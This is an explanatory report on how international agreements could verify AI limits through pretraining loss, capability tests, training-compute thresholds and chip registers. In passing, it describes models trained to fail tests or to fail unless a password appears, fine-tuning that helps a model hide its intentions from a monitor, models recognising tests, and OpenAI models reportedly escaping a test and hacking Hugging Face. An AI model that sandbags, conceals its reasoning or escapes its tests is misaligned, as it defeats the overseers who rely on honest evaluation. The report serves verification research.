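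### How quickly a limit would arrive

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, has analysed how fast the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models is falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of the 13 published models against release date and fitted two straight lines. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

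At the earlier rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months. At the later rate it would take less than five months, and negotiators would hardly have time to agree on a test, let alone develop the safeguards that are supposed to come first.

The steeper line covers less than a year, so it may not continue. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, so some of the fall was a one-time catch-up. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though AI has already contributed to the design of the latest models. Thezvi adds that OpenAI's test text is small and that its change of tokenizer with GPT-4o may have distorted the earlier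 part of the curve.

### Time horizons

A model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do for somebody who wants to use or misuse it. Giving the model tasks measures this more directly. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed 50 percent of the time.

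METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check whether it cheated, and METR fits a curve to the results. A curve of this type has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

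where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon, and *β* describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance at a three-hour task, a 50 percent chance at a 12-hour task and a 20 percent chance at a 48-hour task.

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, compared with about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A test can set an upper bound on a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. If the legal limit had been 24 hours, the result would have been consistent with both compliance and a large violation. Seismologists estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests usually had to allow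 for a factor of two, while the top of this interval is five and a half times the estimate.

More long tasks would narrow the range. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since used new, harder tasks, on which public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November. Somebody has to keep writing such tasks and paying people to spend days on them. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the still incomplete human timings behind two of METR's sources took several researcher-years of work, and expects the cost to grow exponentially.

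The mix of tasks can also affect the result. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60 percent of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed everything in the two-to-four-hour range, where METR had six samples, mostly hacking contests. A company that wanted to stay under a limit might lower its model's estimated horizon by training the model to refuse or fail a few kinds of task.

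Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in practice, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR has found a similar gap. Its *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a widely used automatic test. So a long horizon on tidy, automatically scored tasks can overstate how useful a model is in an office. The gap may be smaller for attackers, since many attacks also have a clear test of success.

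### One score from many tests

The index Kaplan used, from the research institute Epoch AI, relies on item response theory. This method gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the recorded results. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, not every model has to take every test. If model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 put both models on the same scale. When models master an old test, Epoch can add a harder one without starting again.

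The units have no natural meaning, much like IQ points. We have to trust the statistical model to say that the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 140 to 150. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so a seven-point interval is about half a year of progress. That is much narrower than the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, but a company could still spend months near a limit of 155 without anyone being sure which side it was on.

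The parties would also have to agree on which tests to include. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in WeirdML, where a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason is that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. A state that wanted more time before reaching a limit would have reason to propose similar tests. Anthropic's version of the index also includes internal tests, which outsiders cannot repeat.

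### Tests of hacking ability

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test new models' abilities, including hacking. In a capture-the-flag test, examiners hide a short secret text on a computer with a deliberate flaw, and the model passes if it finds the text. In a cyber range, they imitate an organisation's network and count how many steps of an attack the model completes, from the first foothold to full control.

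Such a test measures something that governments already worry about, so its result is easier to interpret than a loss of 0.76. A model that succeeds might still fail against a defended network, because a practice network may have nobody defending it. Failure is even harder to interpret, because developers train models to refuse many hacking requests, and an examiner who can only use the public service may mistake a refusal for inability. Google DeepMind has dealt with this by letting some outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

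Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to require outside testing of AI models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Government agencies or licensed organisations would test for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

### Why a low score proves little

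A model that breaks into a test network is capable of doing so, but one that fails may be capable too, because somebody else may get it to succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts. METR spends part of each evaluation looking for the software that helps a model perform best, and checks that the model had enough tokens. Even so, another team may later find a better setup.

Further training can raise a score much more. GPT-4o scored 127, and o3 scored 149 with almost the same pretraining loss. Even a little training can matter. METR researchers fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. On different tasks, the models' average success rate at controlling their reasoning text rose from 2.9 percent to 8.8 percent. That ability could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor, and a test of the original models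 would have understated what a little training could produce by a factor of three. Anyone who has the weights can do such training after an inspection.

Models can also recognise tests. METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves well, and 36 capability tests. They reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently in it, as Volkswagen's engine software did, and its owner could train it to do so. The finding does not establish that models deliberately do badly on capability tests. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often as the loss falls.

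Estimates of AI's effect on research also have wide margins. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic had set its own limit at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed only about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

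### What a second state would need

METR had interviews, internal test scores and Anthropic's consent. Anthropic then removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. A rival government would be unlikely to accept that judgement. It would want to know that the test was fair, that the owner had not seen the questions in advance, and that the tested model was the one in use.

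The two states would first have to agree on the test conditions as well as the questions. Prompts, tools, the number of attempts and the token limit all affect the score, so the agreement would have to fix them or let the examiners choose them. To measure the model's loss, the agreement would have to specify the text and the unit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared text for all the leading companies.

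Keeping the questions secret is harder. An owner who knew them could train the model to fail, and whoever runs the model will see them during the test. METR protects its private tasks by requiring outside companies that run a model for it to keep no data, but a government would hardly rely on such a promise from a rival. The order of events could help:

1. Each state writes half of the questions and publishes a commitment to them.
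2. The owner publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
3. The states reveal the questions and run the model on a computer that both supervise.
4. Both check the questions and weights against the commitments and record the score.

The owner commits to the weights before seeing the other state's half of the questions, so it can't adapt the weights to them. The examiners can't swap in easier or harder questions afterwards either. But the questions are no longer secret after one use, and replacing each one takes a skilled person several days. Fresh material is much easier to get for a test of loss. Examiners could use newspaper articles published after the owner committed to the weights, and run an old public model on the same articles to allow for differences in difficulty.

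This procedure would not stop an owner from training a model to fail hard tasks unless the prompt contains a password. The best defence is probably to train the model further, as Larsen and colleagues suggest auditors do. Examiners would need to change a copy of the weights, which are what the owner most wants to protect, so they might have to work in the owner's building on machines with no outside connection.

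The owner could link the score to the model in use by supplying proofs, like FlashProve's, that the committed weights produced a sample of its replies. This works if the score comes from a test of the finished model. But pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning changes the weights, so inspectors would also have to establish that the model in use descends from the one they measured. Methods for tracing a model's ancestry might do that if both sets of weights were available.

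None of this would reveal a stronger model that the owner had not declared. METR saw scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public model, but only because the company shared them. Governments may also distrust a low score for reasons that no procedure can address. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* found that people in Washington kept describing China as catching up, although evaluations had consistently put its models behind American ones. Some suspected that the tests had missed something or that China had a secret advantage.

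## Can training computation serve as a threshold?

Examiners need access to a model to test its capability, and its owner may have trained it to do badly on the tests. Training computation is harder to disguise, and developers know roughly how much they will use before they start. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore used it to decide which AI models to regulate, and several draft treaties would use it to license or ban training runs. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the threshold in American law.

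### Two ways to estimate a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at full speed, it does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

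One way to estimate the total is to start from the model and its training data:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

To process a token, the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

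The other way is to start from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and each other. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training, so 10,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation run at about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, they take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

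A hardware estimate can be useful even when some inputs are uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have done at most 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so GPT-4 was below 10²⁶ whatever the utilisation. It was above 10²⁵ if utilisation was more than about 17 percent. At a plausible 35 percent, the total is about 2.2 × 10²⁵.

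An inspector who has both kinds of information can compare them, much as the IAEA compares a plant's books with its measured stock. Suppose a developer declares the 400-billion-weight run above, but its records show 10,000 H100s running for 580 days. Either the chips ran at only about 20 percent utilisation, or roughly half of their computation went into something else.

### What belongs in the total

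For a mixture-of-experts model, the first formula requires the number of weights active for each token, which is about 17 billion out of 400 billion for Llama 4 Maverick. Training such a model on 40 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who used the total number of weights would overestimate this by a factor of about 24.

The hardware formula's result depends on numerical precision. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The LessWrong forum post *my picture of the present in ai* estimates that training a model like Anthropic's Mythos took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming three months on 200,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would have done about half as many operations. A limit in FLOP counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer who switches to 8 bits reaches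 it in about half the time.

Developers also do much of their training after the first long run, or use other models to prepare for it. In the hypothetical example below, the finished model has 100 billion active weights. A model needs about two operations per active weight to generate each token, compared with about six per token during training.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
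| First pretraining run on 80 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10¹³ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| More pretraining of the same weights six months later, on 40 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 20 trillion tokens and trains on them | (2 + 6) × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Synthetic training data: a larger model with 400 billion active weights writes 20 trillion tokens | 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |

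This model exceeds a limit of 10²⁶ only if the counting rule includes every row. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes them all, because it counts the computation for every activity meant to improve the model before release, and it lists synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples. California's law, as passed in 2025, adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining.

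Distillation adds little to the total under any of these rules. Generating a million replies of 1,000 tokens each with a model that has 400 billion active weights takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of a percent of 10²⁶. The original developer may have spent 10²⁶ FLOP on that model, but the copier's total includes none of that.

### From 10²² to 10²⁷

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

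An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 set the first American threshold at 10²⁶ operations and required companies to tell the government about training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number to define the models they regulate, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Both laws require companies to be open about their most powerful models, publish safety plans and report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds that Illinois has enacted a law with similar duties.

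Most treaty proposals go further and would ban training runs above some size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a limit. The strictest is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The other three are Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button", Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

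The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each threshold in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. The costs extend Heim and Koessler's rough 2024 estimates of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, which cover only renting the chips for the final training run.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Who uses it, and for what | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
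| 10²² | Scher: monitoring begins | 3 | $7,000 |
| 10²³ | Scher: ban on further training of an existing model | 29 | $70,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher: ban | 290 | $700,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU: safety duties. Miotti, Aguirre: licence. Al Ramiah: ban | 2,900 | $7 million |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York: safety duties | 29,000 | $70 million |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti, Aguirre: ban | 290,000 | $700 million |

The highest of these thresholds is 100,000 times the lowest. They differ because their proposers disagree about how dangerous today's models are, and because a ban on new superintelligence research needs a much lower threshold than a duty to publish a safety report.

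Even a few chips will reach any total if they run for long enough, so some proposals also limit speed. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit computing capacity above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is about 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, this hardware would take about eight years to reach their limit of 10²⁷ operations. Aguirre would allow ten times that speed, which would reach the same total in 290 days. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which could do 10²² operations in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

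### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator needs a number it can obtain early and cheaply, and that training compute is the best available. A developer can calculate the total from the model's design or from hardware records. Large runs take so much money and so many chips that companies plan them carefully, so a regulator can ask for the number before training starts. It could then require protection against theft, for example, before the weights exist, which is too early for a capability test.

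Outsiders can also check the amount of training computation without seeing the weights or the training data. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, even if it knows nothing about the model.

A developer that deliberately reduces its training compute gets a weaker model if it keeps the same training method. By contrast, according to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer can make its pretraining loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers do not pay for a low loss.

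Because training is expensive, a compute threshold also exempts small developers. A university group or start-up can rarely spend $70 million on one run, and a company that can is able to afford safety tests. Like weapon-usable uranium and plutonium, compute is the scarce ingredient that most would-be developers lack.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually means greater ability, and greater ability usually means greater risk. Each of these links is imperfect. Abilities can appear suddenly even as the loss falls gradually, and risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore want regulators to use compute only to select which models to examine, and to base the safeguards a developer needs on further tests.

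### More ability from each operation

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has been a workable yardstick for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. The compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. If it falls by a factor of *k* each year, a model that once needed *C*₀ operations needs only

*C* = *C*₀ / *k*ᵗ

after *t* years. Suppose *k* is 3. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ after a year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A law with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ would stop covering that ability as soon as methods improved, although the number in the law had not changed.

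Heim and Koessler expected this weakening to be gradual. When they wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so new models seemed likely to pass any fixed limit soon. At that rate, GPT-4's roughly 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have grown to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ in three years. But GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Transformer.

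OpenAI held back on pretraining partly because it was short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. In addition, researchers had found ways to improve models with less computation, especially through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. While OpenAI was holding back, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

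Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that techniques applied after pretraining could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty would. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the technique. Some of these techniques need very little additional training, so counting their FLOP would hardly raise the total.

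More computation at inference can make a model more capable without further training. A model with 100 billion active weights uses about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP to write an answer of 100 tokens. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise fail. A user can run thousands of copies this way, and none of that computation counts towards a training threshold. A limit on computing capacity would cover it, since the copies need chips.

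### What Anthropic disclosed

In the post where he rejected pretraining loss as the sole limit, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes him as saying that many used "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the state of the art, and clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

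This covers most of the models, but not necessarily the strongest. Vladimir_Nesov, a LessWrong user who replied to backslashN, points out that Mythos and Fable could still be above 10²⁶ and guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶. Anthropic has not published a total for each model.

On compute alone, the models below 10²⁶ FLOP fall outside the California and New York definitions. Whether they meet the EU's presumption of systemic risk depends on how far below they are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be well above the EU threshold, while one trained with 8 × 10²⁴ would be below it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an older example that gives a rough idea of the scale. In a March 2025 statement published by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that the model was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $30 million would buy about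 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger.

The American threshold may already have failed in practice. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law did not cover the incident. McCandlish attributes this gap to reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

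The disclosure also gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. Vladimir_Nesov had assumed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active weights and had trained on 120 tokens per weight, or 78 trillion tokens. Multiplying the weights by the tokens and then by six gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, Vladimir_Nesov suggested 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight instead, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one and falls below the American limit, which the old one exceeded. Outsiders have to infer a model's size from clues such as the price of using it.

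Kaplan expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on its internal research. He was arguing for different limits when he made this forecast, and he has better data than his readers. But some companies still want much bigger runs. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁶ would then apply to the largest models but miss smaller ones that were almost as capable.

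### What it would cost to repair the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation. He thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

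A lower limit also covers developers who pose little risk. Heim and Koessler note that the amount of AI computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years, so more organisations can afford a given training run each year. They think this may be a reason to raise a threshold, especially if models just above it prove harmless. Anthropic's proposal addresses the problem by adding a financial test. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, the rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. This works for a domestic law but not for a secret government project, which has no revenue to report.

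For a treaty, the main drawback of a lower threshold is that inspectors have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out data centres with about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. A site of that size needs 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 29 to reach 10²⁵. A developer willing to take 100 days could reach 10²⁵ with 2,900 chips. Even the present American threshold would therefore be difficult to enforce against a state that hid a site just below the detectable size and was prepared to wait.

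BackslashN considers the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public, assuming that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, the published methods would help a covert project. Vladimir_Nesov replies that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and improved methods now need a third of the compute, someone would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

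Negotiators could agree in advance that the limit will fall each year, but they would have to guess the rate. If the treaty assumed a threefold improvement a year and methods improved tenfold, the limit would be about 11 times too high after two years. The rate may also change. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on training methods, even if training runs hardly grow. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally in a comment quoted by thezvi, thinks that gains in compute efficiency already explain a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

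Counting every stage of training would stop a developer from staying below the limit by moving work out of pretraining. Heim and Koessler opposed this in 2024 for practical reasons. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and up to 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so including it would have changed the total little. Developers, often at other companies, fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and somebody would have to update the total each time. They also noted that the research linking compute to ability was about pretraining.

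The first of these reasons has weakened now that companies use so much reinforcement learning. But inspectors counting it would have to distinguish it from ordinary inference, because the model spends much of reinforcement learning generating text. Counting training after pretraining would also not bring the Claude models above the American limit, because McCandlish's figure already includes it.

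Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. The EU does something similar with online platforms, which face extra duties once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number is easy to check, and regulators can then examine those platforms more closely. False alarms do little harm, because a harmless model above the limit only has to undergo some tests, but nobody would test a dangerous model below it. Regulators therefore have to set the limit low enough to catch such models, and pay for more tests as a result. Under a treaty, the test results would also have to convince a rival government, despite all the difficulties of capability testing.

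Another possibility is to measure the compute a company uses for research instead of the compute used to train one model. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In November 2026 a panel appointed by California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would also gain the power to cap that amount.

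A cap on research computation, which is not yet law, would cover a company that trained many small models and never exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in any of them. But a company can use the same chips to serve customers and to run experiments, and the number of operations doesn't show which it was doing.

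## Can AI chips be counted?

Negotiators who cannot tell what chips are being used for might limit the number of chips instead. Of everything that goes into AI, chips are most like missiles because they are discrete objects, only a few firms can make them, and nobody can copy them like a file of weights. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to Scott Alexander's post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

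But there are far more AI chips than missiles. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the world's AI chips add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Most of these chips do civilian work, so finding one is not suspicious in itself. An inspector can tell that a chip is out of place only if a register shows where it should be.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

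Production of the most advanced chips starts with a lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. Only one company makes these machines. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the later steps are concentrated in almost as few companies. Each step also produces something that can be recorded.

| Step | Who does it | What inspectors could record |
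|---|---|---|
| Building lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | The serial number and location of every machine |
| Making the processors in a chip factory, or fab | TSMC, in Taiwan, for almost all advanced ones | Wafers started, and processors that passed or failed testing |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks delivered, and to whom |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | An identifier for each finished chip |
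| Assembling servers | Supermicro, Dell and others | Which chips are in which server, and who bought it |
| Installing servers in a data centre | Mostly large cloud companies | The building, the rack and the date |

Inspectors could check these records against each other. Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers, each with room for 60 processors the size of an H100's, and 75 percent of the processors pass their tests. That makes 45,000 working processors. Each H100 has five stacks of memory, so the packaging plant needs 225,000 stacks. If the memory makers' records show 250,000 delivered, the surplus is enough for another 5,000 chips and would need explaining. A state that wanted to hide those chips would have to falsify the records of several companies, some of them in other countries.

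Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. They add that the parties could halt production if monitoring failed. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include a register of chip locations and six would track production, but only three would send inspectors into the fabs.

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). China has its own chip designer, Huawei, and manufacturer, SMIC, so a complete register would require inspectors at SMIC as well. Counting chips at the fab would not reveal whether anyone had tampered with their circuits. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the defences against such tampering and found that none gives enough protection on its own.

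### Inspecting a declared site

Factory records would cover new chips, but owners would have to declare the chips already in use and let inspectors check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start these checks immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. They also discuss chips that report their own location, but those need better protection against tampering.

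Suppose an owner declares 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers and lists the serial number, server and rack of each chip. Inspectors look for missing chips by picking entries from the list at random and asking to see those chips. They look for undeclared chips by picking racks at random and checking that every chip in them is on the list. As with missiles under New START, a chip in a place where the list does not show it is a violation in itself.

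A printed serial number is easy to move to a broken chip or an empty case. Attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key, is a better check for chips that contain such a key. To show that the chip also works at full speed, the inspector can give it a calculation that a slower chip could not finish in time. Scher and Thiergart regard key theft as the main security problem for chips that report their location. In a count, a stolen key could also let a different chip pass as a missing one.

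Chips also break, so the parties need a rule for when to remove one from the count, as New START had for bombers. A data centre's owner could keep failed chips in a sealed store until an inspector watched them being shredded.

Electricity use provides a separate check on the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip including cooling. If the site draws 13 megawatts, it may contain 3,000 more chips than declared. But a meter would not reveal 100 missing chips, because they account for only 1 percent of the power and the cooling load varies by more than that with the weather. An owner could also increase computing capacity without drawing more power by replacing old chips with newer ones that do more work per watt. Inspectors therefore need chip identifiers to detect small changes.

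### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, each random pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that *n* picks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

To make this 95 percent, *n* has to be about 3/*f*. The table applies the calculation to a declared stock of 100,000 chips. The last row accounts for inspectors not checking the same chip twice, which makes little difference in the other rows.

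| Chips missing | Share of the stock | Chips to check for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | About 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 16 | 0.016% | About 17,000 |

A small team could check 300 chips in a few days, but checking 17,000 would be a partial stocktake. Sampling therefore works much better for a limit that allows for the loss of a thousand chips than for one that allows for only a few.

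The calculation also assumes that chips go missing one at a time, but a smuggler is more likely to take a whole eight-chip server. If inspectors check 300 chips by opening 38 servers, they have made only 38 independent picks, and if 1 percent of the servers are missing, they would find a missing server about a third of the time. They should pick about 300 servers instead.

Inspectors cannot find unregistered chips by sampling from a register. An owner who declares 100,000 chips and keeps another 20,000, undeclared, in a different building will pass every check of the declared stock, however many chips the inspectors examine. Inspectors need a separate way to find that building.

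### How many chips there are

The best public count comes from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which fits a total of 20.2 million. The number of physical chips is different, and production in 2026 has increased both that number and the total in H100-equivalents.

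Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Inspectors with access to these companies' records could therefore account for most of the world's AI chips. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that are harder to trace, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

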